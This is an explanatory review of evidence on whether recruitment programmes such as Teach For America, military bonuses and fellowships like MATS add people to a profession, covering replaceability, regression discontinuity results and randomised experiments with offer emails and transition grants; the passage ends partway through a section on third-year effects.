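# Do recruitment programmes change who enters a profession? Evidence from Teach For America, military enlistment and similar programmes

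## What it means for recruitment to add people to a profession

A recruitment programme is an organised attempt to bring people into a line of work. Teach For America selects university graduates and places them in American schools in low-income areas for two years. The US military pays enlistment bonuses, advertises and stations recruiters around the country. Governments offer scholarships to trainee teachers, and research funders offer fellowships to people starting scientific careers. More recently, AI safety talent programmes have tried to bring people into work on reducing risks from advanced AI through fellowships, courses and camps. The funders of these programmes want to know how many people are in the profession because of them.

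Programmes often cite a placement rate as evidence that they add people to a profession. MATS, a 12-week research fellowship in AI safety, told applicants for its summer 2026 round that about 80% of its alumni now work directly in AI safety or security, though elsewhere it limits this figure to alumni who graduated before 2025. Even if the figure is exactly right, one cannot tell from it how many of those alumni would be doing the same work if the fellowship had never existed. That depends on the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened to the same people and posts without the programme, and nobody can observe that outcome.

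Selection makes a placement rate even harder to interpret. A programme with many applicants picks those who are most talented and most committed to the field, who may well be the most likely to have entered it anyway. A programme that chose its participants well but did nothing for them could also report an 80% placement rate.

### Who counts as added

An additional entrant would not have entered the profession at all without the programme. A relabelled entrant enters through the programme but would have entered anyway by another route. A brought-forward entrant would have entered later without the programme.

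A scholarship for physics teachers can attract three kinds of recruit. A graduate who turns down a job at a bank to accept it is additional. One who already had a place on an ordinary training course and switches to the funded one is relabelled, because schools get the same teacher they would have had, at a higher price. An engineer who had planned to start teaching at 45 but starts at 35 because of the scholarship is brought forward.

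Whether that engineer counts as an extra teacher depends on when researchers measure. They would correctly find a gain of one teacher after two years and no gain after fifteen. If the engineer retires at the same age either way, schools have gained ten years of teaching but no extra teacher. The value of those years depends on how urgent the shortage was.

Some studies make it possible to calculate the additional share, which is the programme's effect on entering the profession divided by its effect on entering the programme. Suppose a scholarship puts 200 more people on its own training course and raises the number who become teachers by 50. The additional share is 50/200, or 25%. The other 150 either would have become teachers by another route or never became teachers.

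### Two questions and a formula

Assessing a recruitment programme's impact requires knowing whether its recruits would have entered the profession anyway, and whether someone equally good would have filled their posts. Displacement occurs when a recruit takes a post that someone else would have filled. A programme can attract people who would not otherwise have entered the profession and still displace equally good candidates. If it persuades a banker to teach at a school that had four other good candidates for the job, the banker is an additional entrant, but the school is no better staffed than before.

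Writers on career choice call this problem replaceability. MacAskill (2014), in *Replaceability, career choice, and making a difference*, used it as one of four arguments for weighing charity work against a lucrative career. In the standard illustration, from the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, a surgeon performs 100 life-saving operations, but another surgeon would probably have taken the job, so the first one's impact is smaller than 100 lives. The relevant comparison, in the EA Forum's definition, is with the next most likely candidate. 80,000 Hours' *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015) later qualified this. When someone turns down a skilled job, the post often stays empty because no suitable substitute exists.

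*Replaceability with differing priorities*, an essay from the same debate, notes that a displaced candidate may take another post and displace whoever would have held it. The profession gains one person if this chain of displacement ends at a post that would have stayed empty, but stays the same size if it ends with someone who gives up and goes elsewhere.

Both questions fit into one line of arithmetic:

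net addition = participants × (share in the field with the programme − share in the field without it) × (1 − share of their posts that others would have filled equally well)

In a hypothetical programme with 100 participants, 80 now work in the field, but 50 of those would have worked there anyway. Other people would have filled 60% of the remaining 30 posts equally well. The net addition is therefore 100 × (0.80 − 0.50) × (1 − 0.60) = 12 people. If the programme cost $3 million, it spent $37,500 for each participant now in the field and $250,000 for each person it added.

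An 80% placement rate fits a wide range of answers, as some further invented cases make plain:

| Of 100 participants, in the field with the programme | In the field without it | Posts others would have filled equally well | Net addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 20 | 10% | 54 |
| 80 | 50 | 10% | 27 |
| 80 | 50 | 60% | 12 |
| 80 | 70 | 60% | 4 |
| 80 | 80 | any share | 0 |

The formula treats quality crudely. A recruit slightly better than the runner-up counts as zero extra people if the two are judged equally good, and as one if they are not. The formula also ignores timing, so the engineer who starts ten years early counts as one or zero depending on the year of the count. It omits posts that recruits create, which could matter a good deal in a young field. MATS reports that around 10% of its alumni have co-founded AI safety startups, and a founder who hires five people has opened five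 posts. The formula also omits what the recruit would have done in the profession they gave up.

### Estimating what would have happened anyway

Counting a programme's participants is easy and tracing where they now work is tedious, but estimating what share of them would be in the field without the programme is harder. *Quality in policy impact evaluation (QPIE)*, the British government's guide to evaluation designs, updated in May 2026, ranks ways to make such estimates by how confidently an evaluator can attribute a change to the policy, with random allocation first and designs with no comparison group last.

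Under random assignment, an organisation with 200 suitable applicants for 100 places draws lots, and a researcher later compares how many winners and losers work in the profession. Because only chance separates the two groups, the losers' careers indicate what the winners would have done without a place. The usual objection is that it is wrong to withhold something useful by lot, which *QPIE* considers easy to overcome where demand exceeds supply. The main weakness for recruitment is that winners and losers may be competing for the same jobs. If twenty equally good applicants want ten posts, and ten of them win places on a course that makes them slightly more attractive to employers, the winners will take all ten posts. The comparison then gives an effect of 100 percentage points, even though the profession is no larger than it would have been without the course.

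When a programme does not admit people by lottery, researchers can sometimes use its admission scores instead, as they have at Teach For America. In a cutoff comparison (regression discontinuity), they compare applicants who scored just above the line with those who scored just below it. If the line is at 70, applicants with 71 and 69 points are much alike, so a sudden jump in later careers at 70 should come from the programme. This works only if people cannot precisely control which side of the line they fall on, a condition that *A Practical Introduction to Regression Discontinuity Designs* (Cattaneo, Idrobo and Titiunik, 2019) treats as central. In admissions, assessors who raise a favoured applicant's score from 69 to 70 are at least as great a danger as applicants who control their own scores. Competition for the same jobs can distort this comparison too.

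The main weakness of the cutoff comparison is that its result holds only for marginal applicants, those close to the line between acceptance and rejection. Cattaneo and colleagues stress that the effect at the cutoff is generally not representative of people with scores further away. The programme may have changed little for the strongest applicants if they had other ways into the profession, or a lot if they had tempting offers outside it, and the comparison cannot show which. It is therefore much more useful to a funder deciding whether to expand a programme from 60 places to 70 than to one deciding whether to close it.

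Organisations do not always apply their cutoffs strictly, and people who clear them do not always accept. Cattaneo, Idrobo and Titiunik (2023), in the second volume of *A Practical Introduction to Regression Discontinuity Designs*, analyse a Colombian scholarship for poor students with high exam marks. About two thirds of the 23,132 students in their data were eligible, and only 40% received the money. Researchers can correct for this by taking the jump at the cutoff in the share of applicants who later work in the profession and dividing it by the jump in the share who join the programme. In another invented example, 75% of applicants just above the cutoff join, while 5% of those just below it get in on a second attempt, a jump of 70 points. The share who later work in the profession rises from 40% to 61%, a jump of 21 points. The additional share is therefore 21/70, or 30%.

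That 30% describes only the people who join if they clear the line and stay out if they don't. It also assumes that clearing the line affects people only by leading them to join. A rejection letter that put someone off the whole profession would break this assumption and make the programme look more effective than it is. The division becomes unreliable when the jump in participation is small, because the divisor is then close to zero. Cattaneo and colleagues advise researchers to divide only when the jump is clear in the data (an F-statistic, the usual measure of its strength, of 20 or more), and otherwise to report just the effect of clearing the line.

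Television advertisements and many bonuses have no list of applicants or admission scores, so researchers use statistics to compare places and months and see whether enlistments rose more where and when the army spent more. If enlistments rose by 8% in districts that got a larger bonus and by 3% in districts that did not, the researcher attributes the difference of 5 percentage points to the bonus. This is valid only if enlistments in the two groups of districts would have followed parallel trends without the larger bonus, and *QPIE* counts the design as strong only if there is good evidence that they did so in the past.

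The main weakness is that armies choose when and where to spend based partly on recruiting conditions. Commanders may raise bonuses when recruiting is going badly, which makes bonuses look less effective than they are, or send recruiters to towns where enlistment is easy, which makes recruiters look more effective. Researchers adjust for unemployment, wages and other factors they can measure, but readers have to judge whether those adjustments are enough. One advantage over comparing individual applicants is that this approach counts everyone who joins in a district, so the total does not change if one recruit merely takes another's place there. If researchers also look at later months, they can detect whether some people merely enlisted earlier than they otherwise would have, because a good month would be followed by a poor one.

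### Asking the participants

The cheapest method is to ask people what they would have done without the programme. This requires no comparison group. But economists have checked such answers against experiments and found that they matched the results poorly.

Smith, Whalley and Wilcox (2021), in *Are Participants Good Evaluators?*, studied three American employment programmes that had been tested in randomised trials: the Job Training Partnership Act, the National Supported Work Demonstration and Connecticut's Jobs First. They used the trial data to predict how much each programme had helped different kinds of participant, then checked whether those with larger predicted benefits gave the programme more credit. They found essentially no relationship in the first two programmes and a modest one in Jobs First, mainly among older participants. They suspect the relationship appeared there because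 the survey question was better worded.

In the job-training data, Smith, Whalley and Wilcox found in *Are Program Participants Good Evaluators?* that participants gave the programme more credit when they had received more intensive services, when they were doing well afterwards, and when they were doing better than before. These are reasonable things for a participant to consider, but none of them involves a comparison with life without the programme. Similarly, an alumnus of a fellowship who now has the job they wanted may reasonably credit the fellowship without knowing whether they would have got the job anyway.

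People do not seem to exaggerate a programme's benefits by a steady amount, so their answers may not even reveal who gained most. In *Can business owners form accurate counterfactuals?*, McKenzie (2016) surveyed entrants to a business-plan competition that was also an experiment, with prizes averaging $50,000, and asked winners and losers how they would have fared with the opposite result. Winners overestimated how much the prize had helped them, both in staying in business and in growing. Losers were about right on the chance of running a firm at all, though the true effect was so large that they had little room to overestimate it. They greatly overestimated how much their firms would have grown. The answers also did not correctly rank which groups benefited most.

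Findings about job trainees and entrepreneurs may not apply to trainee teachers or research fellows, because "would you have become a teacher?" may be an easier question than "how much more would you have sold?". A graduate with a signed offer from a bank has some evidence of what they would otherwise have done, but few people know what they would have done a year later, after another round of applications. Surveys also reach some people more readily than others. *Where do MATS alumni go?*, an analysis of 123 alumni responses, notes that engaged and successful alumni are heavily over-represented. Even a candid and well-informed respondent can describe only their own career. The employer, who knows who came second, is better placed to judge whether someone equally good would have filled the post.

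## Teach For America's admission cutoffs

Teach For America places graduates, most of them without teacher training, in schools for two years. Its founder, Wendy Kopp, proposed it in her undergraduate thesis at Princeton. In 1990, its first year, 2,500 people applied for 500 places. In 2010, more than 46,000 applied for just over 4,000 places (Dobbie and Fryer, 2015, *The Impact of Voluntary Youth Service on Future Outcomes*). The applicants included 12% of all final-year students at Ivy League universities. New recruits fell from 6,000 in 2012 to 1,600 in 2022 (Sparks, 2026, *Teach For America’s Tutoring Focus Is Now Helping Drive Teacher Recruitment*), then rose to 2,300 in the 2025–26 school year (Burleigh, 2026, *Just like during Great Recession-era job struggle, Gen Z graduates are pouring into education*).

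*How Teach for America Affects Beliefs About Education* (Conn, Lovison and Mo, 2020) describes two aims of the organisation. The short-term aim is for recruits to improve results in their own classrooms during their two years. The long-term aim is for the experience to shape their values and later careers, so that alumni keep working against educational inequality as teachers, heads of schools, officials or politicians.

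Only about a quarter of the recruits are still in the classroom after five years, and critics have long complained about how soon they leave. Like a placement rate, that figure means little without a counterfactual. Dobbie and Fryer therefore asked whether the recruits stay in education longer than they would have without the programme, rather than whether they stay longer than other teachers.

### From an interview score to an estimate

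Applicants who reach the final stage teach a sample lesson, join a group discussion, complete a written exercise and have an interview. Assessors grade them on seven qualities, including perseverance, critical thinking and commitment to the organisation's mission. Until 2006 an applicant could get in by meeting any one of six combinations of minimum grades. In 2007 Teach For America began combining the grades into a single score, a weighted average meant to predict how effective the applicant would be in the classroom. The single score made it possible to compare applicants on either side of a cutoff.

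Teach For America had no official pass mark. It used the scores as a guide and admitted people until it had filled its places, so Dobbie and Fryer had to estimate the cutoff from the data. They tried every possible cutoff at intervals of 0.0001 and kept the one that best separated applicants with offers from applicants without. Assessors would have found it hard to push a favoured applicant over the cutoff, because they graded people months before anyone knew how many places there would be. A test for an unusual cluster of scores just above the cutoff found none.

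Teach For America did not apply the cutoff strictly. Staff almost always accepted applicants with very high scores and rejected those with very low ones, but they reread applications near the cutoff. About 20% of applicants who received an offer declined it. At the cutoff, the share of applicants with an offer jumped by 42 percentage points, and the share who went on to complete two years of service jumped by 35.5 points.

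Between April 2010 and May 2011, one to two years after the 2007 recruits had finished, Dobbie and Fryer surveyed everyone who had reached the final interview that year. The share working in education was 15.4 points higher just above the cutoff than just below it. Dividing one jump by the other gives the effect of serving:

15.4 ÷ 35.5 ≈ 43.3 percentage points

Working backwards, 43.3 × 0.355 gives a jump of about 15 points. Among 1,000 applicants just above the line, about 355 more served than among 1,000 just below it, and 154 more later worked in education. The calculation attributes all 154 to the 355 extra people who served. The other 201 people who served either would have worked in education anyway or had left it by the time of the survey.

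| Outcome, 2007 applicants | All alumni | All non-alumni | Jump at the cutoff, in points (standard error) | Effect of serving, in points (standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works in a K-12 school | 51.7% | 19.3% | 13.0 (4.6) | 36.5 (12.9) |
| Works in education | 62.2% | 24.3% | 15.4 (4.8) | 43.3 (13.3) |
| Interested in working in education | 60.4% | 50.3% | 5.8 (5.2) | 15.5 (13.8) |
| Prefers teaching to finance at equal pay | 89.4% | 88.2% | −0.3 (3.3) | −0.9 (8.8) |

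K-12 schools teach children from kindergarten to the end of secondary school. The "education" measure also counts people who work for non-profit organisations focused on these schools, including Teach For America's own staff. It excludes people who work for universities or government, such as officials in a state education department. Both measures include staff who do not teach.

The additional share for marginal applicants is therefore about 43% for education and 37% for schools, one to two years after service. If marginal recruits had the same careers as alumni in general, 62 in every 100 were working in education. Subtracting the 43 added by the programme leaves 19 who would have been there without it. On this rough calculation, about three in ten of the marginal alumni working in education were relabelled or brought-forward entrants, and the other seven were additional, at least at the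 time of the survey.

### How firm the estimate is

The jump in service at the cutoff is large and clear, with an F-statistic of about 65. Cattaneo and colleagues recommend at least 20 before dividing the jump in careers by the jump in service. The jump in careers is estimated much less precisely. The resulting effect on working in education has a standard error of 13.3 percentage points, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 17 to 69 points.

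The size of the effect also depends on how the curves are fitted on each side of the cutoff. On an index of involvement in education that combines all the questions about jobs and career preferences, the preferred curves give an effect of 0.96 standard deviations. Straight lines give 0.70, and the same curves fitted only to the two thirds of respondents nearest the cutoff give 2.04. Every estimate is positive, so there is good reason to believe that serving kept some people in education, but much less reason to treat 43.3 as a precise figure.

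Only 39.8% of alumni and 26.6% of non-alumni answered the survey, even though Dobbie and Fryer entered everyone in a draw for $5,000 and telephoned the non-alumni who had not answered their emails. They found no jump in the response rate at the cutoff, which is the right check but not a very sensitive one. If serving accounted for the 13-point gap in response, the rate should have jumped by about 5 points at the cutoff. Their estimate was −0.3 points with a standard error of 2.7, so a 5-point jump is only just inside the margin of error.

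Even with equal response rates, the two groups could differ in who chose to answer. Rejected applicants who still cared about education may have been the most likely to respond, which would make the programme's effect look too small. The effect would look too large if those who had become teachers by another route did not want to help with a survey about Teach For America. It is mildly reassuring that non-alumni who answered only after a telephone call were about as likely to work in education as those who had answered the first emails.

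Public records can avoid some of these problems. In *Civilian national service programs can powerfully increase youth voter turnout*, Mo, Holbein and Elder (2022) linked applicants from the 2007 to 2015 rounds to a national file of registered voters. They found that applicants just above the cutoff later voted at rates 5.7 to 8.6 percentage points higher than those just below. But they had to limit their main analysis to the 27% who had answered a survey, because they needed to know which state each person now lived in. Researchers could use teaching licences or school payrolls to track careers in the same way.

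The timing of the main cohort may have inflated the result. People who joined in 2007 finished in the summer of 2009, during a severe recession, when teachers had unusually good reasons to keep their jobs. Applications to Teach For America rose by 40% that year, according to Burleigh. Most near-miss applicants had by then had two years to settle into another occupation. In a stronger economy, more alumni might have left for law firms and consultancies as soon as their two years were up.

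Dobbie and Fryer also surveyed applicants from 2003 to 2006. Those years had no single score, so they compared people whose grades met one of the six qualifying combinations with people whose grades did not, after adjusting for each grade separately. This works only if, after that adjustment, the combination affects someone's later career solely through admission. The assumption would fail if, for example, applicants who are both very persevering and very well organised do better in schools than the two qualities would separately predict. Applicants who qualified were also about ten percentage points more likely to answer the survey than those who did not, a gap that was absent in 2007 and could bias the comparison.

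The older results, though limited, are consistent with this. The effect on the index of involvement in education was positive and statistically significant in every cohort, including people who had finished about five years earlier. That is some evidence against rejected applicants soon catching up by entering education later. But the index mixes jobs with preferences, so it cannot show how many rejected applicants later entered education.

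Another problem is that Dobbie and Fryer counted people as having served only if they completed both years. Somebody who taught for a year, left the programme and took a job at another school therefore counts as not having served. Any effect on such people is included in the numerator of the estimate but not the denominator, which makes the effect of completing service look too big.

In a later survey about beliefs, Conn and colleagues checked whether admission itself had an effect. Among people who had received offers, those who served differed from those who did not on 15 of 19 questions, after adjustment for background. This suggests that classroom experience, and not merely being accepted, changed people's opinions. They did not run the same check on careers.

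Serving in Teach For America raised the share of people interested in working in education by an estimated 15.5 percentage points, but the standard error was 13.8, so the true effect could be zero or very large. It also didn't change how many people would choose teaching over finance at the same salary, since nearly nine in ten of both alumni and non-alumni already would. Half of the non-alumni said they were interested in working in education, but only a quarter were doing so. The programme may have worked more by giving people who were already interested in education a job, a certificate and some experience than by making people interested, though the figures are too imprecise to settle this.

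White and Asian applicants seem to have responded more than Black and Hispanic applicants (1.00 standard deviations compared with 0.48 on the same index). The difference remained statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons, but the sample included only 271 Black and Hispanic respondents.

### People who turned the offer down

In 2009, the sociologists Doug McAdam and Cynthia Brandt published a much less flattering result in *Assessing the Effects of Voluntary Youth Service*. Kopp had invited the research after reading McAdam's book about how volunteering for the civil rights movement in Mississippi in the summer of 1964 greatly changed the volunteers' lives. According to Viadero (2010), McAdam and Brandt surveyed the participants of 1993 to 1998 and compared those who completed two years with those who dropped out and people who turned down an offer.

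The Hechinger Report's *Teach For America results* states that 82% of those who declined a place had since done some kind of voluntary service, compared with 73% of those who completed the programme. In an interview in Gibson's *The Problem of Solo Civic Engagement* (2010), McAdam said that people who had completed the programme also ranked lowest of the three groups on "pro-social" employment, which included teaching, non-profit work and some kinds of legal practice. All three groups were very active compared with others their age.

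This comparison is weak evidence against the cutoff result, which it appears to contradict. Everyone in it had impressed the assessors, which removes one source of bias, but those who declined chose to do so, probably for reasons closely related to their later careers. An accepted applicant who already has a place on a teaching course or a job at a legal-aid charity has good reason to decline, while one with no firm plans is more likely to accept. Ten years later the first may well be doing more public service than the second, even if Teach For America's effect on the second was entirely positive. Those who dropped out also chose to do so, whereas near-miss applicants were rejected because they scored just below a cutoff that nobody could see.

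Both results could also be right, because they concern different outcomes. If Teach For America moves someone from a homelessness charity to a primary school, it adds one person to education and nobody to pro-social employment. The groups also differ, since McAdam and Brandt studied everyone accepted in the 1990s and the cutoff estimate describes only marginal applicants in 2007.

McAdam traced the shortfall to just under 20% of those who completed the programme, who were disillusioned and felt they had been ineffective teachers. Without them, the alumni were statistically indistinguishable from the people who had declined. This suggests how the programme might put people off, but the comparison is not fair because it removes the alumni with the worst experiences while keeping everyone who declined, some of whom would presumably have been disillusioned too if they had joined.

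Kopp objected that the research had not measured whether Teach For America achieved its purpose, which was to produce leaders who understand educational inequality and act on it. Dobbie and Fryer's cutoff study came closer to measuring this. They found that serving made people 35.5 points more likely to agree strongly that the achievement gap between richer and poorer areas is solvable.

### Tutors who apply to teach

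Teach For America now also runs a less demanding programme, the Ignite fellowship, for students who have not yet graduated. Fellows work three to five hours a week for 14 weeks, mostly tutoring two or three pupils online, and are paid $1,000 a semester, according to Teach For America's *Show Up for Students*. In spring 2026 Ignite had 5,500 tutors, while the main programme had 4,170 first- and second-year teachers. The chief executive, Aneesh Sohoni, told Sparks that the tutors are often not studying education and had not planned to teach.

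*Tutor-to-Teacher Pipeline* (Jung, Robinson and Loeb, 2025) uses the fellowship's admission cutoff to examine whether tutoring leads people towards teaching. It covers about 6,000 applicants from seven rounds between 2021 and 2024 and checks which of them later applied to the two-year teaching programme. Tutoring raised the share who applied from 6.7% to nearly 19%, a gain of 12 points. The paper's abstract for an April 2026 conference gives the same estimate.

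The effect was 14 points among students outside education, though significant only at the 10% level, and there was little effect among those studying education. This is what one would expect if the fellowship mostly attracts new people to teaching and gives a fellowship place to others who would have taught anyway. The gain was 22 points for men, more than double the gain for women, and 35 points for Hispanic students. The figure for Hispanic students contrasts with the weaker effects that Dobbie and Fryer found among Black and Hispanic applicants to the main programme, but the outcomes are very different and estimates for small groups are imprecise.

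Jung and colleagues had Teach For America's application records, so they did not have to rely on survey responses. But the records cover only applications to Teach For America, which also ran the tutoring, and do not show whether applicants went into teaching by other routes. A student whom Teach For America had just turned down for a few hours of tutoring a week could reasonably conclude that it would not want them as a full-time teacher, and apply to a university training course instead. Such a student would widen the gap in applications at the cutoff without changing the number of teachers. Rejection is therefore likely to affect the outcome directly, which would exaggerate the effect of tutoring.

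Most applications also do not lead to a Teach For America job. The programme accepted 14% of its applicants in 2013, and those it accepts can decline or drop out. Sparks reports that more than 500 tutors have moved into the teaching programme so far. If the proportions at the cutoff held for all of them, and tutoring did not affect their chances of admission, about 36% (6.7 ÷ 18.7), or 180 people, would have joined anyway. The other 320 would be extra recruits for Teach For America, but it is unknown how many of them would have become teachers by another route.

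### The applicants had already applied

Both cutoff comparisons include only people who applied, so they measure the effect of admission but not the effect of the recruiting campaign on students who might otherwise never have considered teaching. Teach For America puts great effort into persuading students at selective universities to apply, and this campaign may matter as much as the offer of a place.

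The two effects can easily differ. Suppose a history student hears a recruiter speak, applies, narrowly misses a place and then trains as a teacher through a state course. The profession has gained a teacher because of Teach For America. In the cutoff comparison, however, this student counts among those who enter education without a place, which makes the programme's effect look smaller. Mo and colleagues found that more than a third of non-participants had worked in education, and nobody knows how many of them would have done so if no recruiter had come to their campus.

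The campaign could also reduce the number of teachers. A student who had planned to take an ordinary training course might apply to Teach For America instead, miss the cutoff after the course's deadline has passed, and take an office job. The comparison would then count every similar applicant just above the cutoff as a teacher added by the programme, though all of them would have become teachers without it.

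Teach For America has also run randomised experiments with people who already held an offer, but these begin even later in the recruitment process. Measuring the recruiting campaign's effect would require varying the recruiting itself, for example by randomly choosing which universities recruiters visit and then counting how many graduates of each university become teachers by any route.

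## Teach For America's experiments with offer letters and transition money

More than a fifth of the people Teach For America accepted in its 2011–12 admissions round turned down the offer, and others withdrew before the school year began. The organisation let economists test whether changing the offer email, or giving recruits extra money to help them reach their first payday, would get more of them to start teaching. The experiments assigned both at random, so they avoid many of the doubts about the cutoff comparisons. However, they measure the effect of a small inducement, not of the whole programme.

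### One sentence in the offer email

Coffman, Featherstone and Kessler (2017), in *Can Social Information Affect What Job You Choose and Keep?*, compared 3,337 accepted applicants who received the standard offer email with 3,348 who received the same email plus one sentence. In that sentence, Teach For America said that more than 84% of the previous year's accepted applicants had decided to join and that it hoped they would too. The standard email already expressed a similar hope, so the only substantial addition was the 84% figure.

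Of those sent the standard email, 77.3% accepted. The extra sentence raised acceptance by 1.8 percentage points, or about 60 people, roughly 8% of those who would otherwise have declined. An effect this small is hard to separate from chance even with 6,685 people. The estimated gain was 1.7 points (significant at the 10% level) after adjusting only for when people applied and whether they got their preferred assignment, and 2.2 points (significant at the 5% level) after also adjusting for their backgrounds.

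The effect was still present in autumn 2013, at the start of the second year of teaching, when 58% of the people who had received the standard email remained with Teach For America and the share was about 3 points higher among those whose email had included the extra sentence. The sentence therefore does not seem to have led people into a job they soon regretted. Its effect on their beliefs faded sooner. In a June 2012 survey, people who had received the sentence within the previous 14 weeks gave higher guesses of that year's acceptance rate than people who had not received it, but those who had received it five or seven months earlier did not. The information apparently mattered during the two weeks or so that people had to decide.

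The sentence seems to have swayed only marginal applicants, as one would expect. Coffman and colleagues found that it raised the share working for Teach For America by about 3 to 5 percentage points in three groups with below-average acceptance rates: people who had not been given both their preferred region and their preferred subject, people whom interviewers had rated a weaker fit with the organisation's aims, and people who said they had not been certain of joining. It had no detectable effect on everyone else.

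These subgroup results are less reliable than the overall one. The researchers learned about the fit scores only after the experiment, and people reported their earlier certainty only after reading the email. The differences between groups are also imprecise. Acceptance rose by 3.2 points among people with a disappointing assignment and by 1.0 point among the rest, a gap that could easily be due to chance. More convincingly, the researchers found the same pattern when they used background information to predict how likely each person was to accept, with a larger effect among those less likely to do so.

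These results don't show how many teachers the sentence added, because the researchers knew only who was working for Teach For America. Suppose an applicant is offered a place in rural Mississippi and would have turned it down for a job at a Chicago school. If the sentence persuades her to accept, she is a relabelled entrant, because she would have taught anyway. People with disappointing assignments had an obvious reason to prefer another route into teaching, and they were among those who responded most. The 1.8 points are therefore the denominator of the additional share, and nobody measured the numerator, which is the part of that increase made up of people who would not otherwise have taught.

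Even Teach For America may have gained fewer than 60 recruits, because it stops admitting people once its places are full. If more people accepted early in the year, it could have made fewer offers later. But the sentence cost nothing to add, and Teach For America later put a similar line in all its offer letters.

### Money before the first payday

Recruits attend about six weeks of training in the summer, often move to a new city, and pay for exams and certificates, all before schools start paying them in the autumn. Teach For America offers grants and interest-free loans to cover these costs, and about 40% of the people it accepts apply for them. Staff estimate each applicant's expenses and subtract what the applicant can contribute, which depends mainly on cash in the bank.

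The package cannot exceed the estimated expenses, so some applicants with debts get less than they need. An applicant with $6,000 of expenses and no savings gets $6,000. An applicant with the same expenses whose debts put their estimated contribution at minus $500 also gets $6,000, despite needing more. About a tenth of applicants, the neediest, had a negative contribution. On average, they had $241 in the bank, about $6,500 of credit card debt and $19,700 of private student loans. Only about a quarter of them were finishing university; the rest were older graduates, many changing careers.

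Coffman, Conlon and colleagues (2019), in *Liquidity Affects Job Choice*, randomly varied the packages of transition money offered to 7,295 applicants due to start teaching in 2015, 2016 or 2017. A control group got standard packages, while other applicants got an extra $600 as either a grant or a loan. Partway through, the researchers added a group that got an extra $1,200 as a grant. Applicants with larger packages did not know that theirs had been increased.

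After two years, the extra money had made no detectable difference overall and had worked only in the neediest tenth. Dividing a sample into ten groups creates a good chance of finding a striking result in one of them by luck, and the researchers had not registered a plan in advance. Their entry in a public trial registry, also called *Liquidity Affects Job Choice* (2019), dates from almost a year after the experiment ended.

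The researchers used the third year to check the result. They repeated the same offers in the two neediest tenths of applicants and raised the extra sum to $1,800 in the other eight. In the neediest tenth, the share who joined rose by 9.8 percentage points with a $600 loan, 14.8 with a $600 grant and 21.9 with a $1,200 grant. Only the last increase was clearly statistically significant, since that year's control group contained only 70 of the neediest applicants, but all three were close to or above the earlier results. Among the better-off applicants, even the $1,800 offer did not increase joining.

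Across all three years, 61% of the neediest tenth of applicants joined when offered a standard package. An extra $600 loan raised this by 12.2 percentage points, a $600 grant by 11.4 and a $1,200 grant by 17.1. Among all other applicants offered standard packages, 76% joined, so an extra $600 closed most of the gap.

Loans worked as well as grants, even though a grant makes a recruit $600 richer and an interest-free loan only lets them spend $600 now and repay it over the next two years. If people had been weighing teaching against better-paid work, grants should have had the larger effect. Instead, the neediest applicants seem to have lacked the cash to get through the summer. In a later survey, 24% of those in the control group who had needed more money said a lender, friend or relative had refused them at least once, compared with 14% of better-off applicants.

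Standard packages for the neediest recruits already averaged almost $5,000, so the experiment measured the effect of another few hundred dollars. Nobody has tested how many recruits would drop out if Teach For America withdrew the $5,000, and that effect could be much larger.

### Tracing the people who did not join

The extra 12 recruits per 100 applicants may include people who would have become teachers anyway. Almost everyone in the experiment had told Teach For America that they would join, and someone who wants to teach but cannot afford to move can look for a school closer to home.

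Coffman and colleagues first tried to settle this with the survey. Among the neediest applicants who answered, each extra $100 raised the share joining Teach For America by 1.57 percentage points and the share teaching anywhere by 1.11 points, and lowered the share in private-sector jobs by 1.13 points. Those jobs paid about $42,700 a year, slightly less than the $43,300 for teaching with Teach For America, but they may have started sooner and cost less to take up. The survey's main problem was that only 52.5% of the neediest applicants answered. In the experiment as a whole, people who had not joined were also less likely to answer, and theirs were the jobs the researchers most needed to know about.

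For *Liquidity for teachers* (2023), Coffman, Conlon and colleagues therefore had seven research assistants spend 13 months searching for all 7,295 people on LinkedIn and, where that failed, on social media, in teacher directories and on classroom websites. The assistants found at least some employment history for 6,036. The researchers combined this with the survey and Teach For America's own records, and counted people as not teaching if no source had any information about them.

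| Outcome, neediest tenth | Share with a standard package | Effect of each extra $100, in points (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| Starts with Teach For America | 61.1% | 1.80 (0.41) |
| Completes the two years | 47.3% | 1.53 (0.47) |
| Teaches anywhere, year one | 73.5% | 1.17 (0.37) |
| Teaches anywhere, year two | 68.6% | 0.70 (0.43) |
| Teaches anywhere, year three | 56.6% | 0.44 (0.48) |

The additional share in the first year is therefore:

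1.17 ÷ 1.80 = 65%

Of every 100 people whom the money brought into the programme, about 65 would not otherwise have been teaching that year. The other 35 would have been teaching at some other school. This is an unusually direct measurement, because the researchers varied one thing at random and then looked for everyone, including those who never joined. But it is imprecise. Even if the 1.80 were exactly right, the margin of error on the 1.17 means that the share who would not otherwise have been teaching could be anywhere from about 25% to 100%.

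The search changed the estimates considerably. Without it, and with people who had no records still counted as non-teachers, the first-year effect on teaching would have been 1.63 points and the additional share 91%. Many people with standard packages had found teaching jobs outside Teach For America, which its records did not cover. A programme that keeps good records on its participants and poor ones on everyone else will overstate its additional share in the same way. After the search, the researchers had first-year information on 93% of the neediest people in the control group, so they probably missed few teachers.

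### Some of them would have come later

Teach For America's own records suggest that most of the effect lasted. Each extra $100 in transition money raised the share who completed two years by 1.53 percentage points, which is 85% of its effect on the share who started. But the effect on the share teaching anywhere had fallen to 0.70 points by the second year, because more of the people who got no extra money had by then started teaching by other routes.

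If Teach For America offered an extra $100 to each of 10,000 applicants like those in the neediest tenth, it would have 180 more teachers in the first year. Only 117 more of the applicants would be teaching anywhere, because the other 63 would have taught elsewhere without the extra money. At the start of the second year, the programme would still have 158 more teachers, but only 70 more of the applicants would be teaching anywhere. The number who would otherwise have been teaching elsewhere would therefore be 88, up from 63 a year earlier.

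Those 25 people counted as additional entrants in the first year, but without the money they would have become teachers a year later. The rest of the fall from 117 to 70 comes from 22 people leaving Teach For America.

This split is rough because all the figures are net differences between groups, and the whole fall from 1.17 to 0.70 could be chance (p = 0.08). The second-year effect is on the edge of significance at the 10% level. But among people who taught in the first year, those with larger packages were about as likely as the others to be teaching in the second. There is therefore little sign that the extra recruits were unusually quick to leave the profession, which supports the idea that people in the control group were catching up.

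### Three answers for the third year

By the third year, after the two-year commitment had ended, the estimated effect was 0.44 points per $100, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At first sight, this is much less encouraging than the cutoff comparison, in which serving raised the share of people working in schools by 36.5 points one to two years after they finished.

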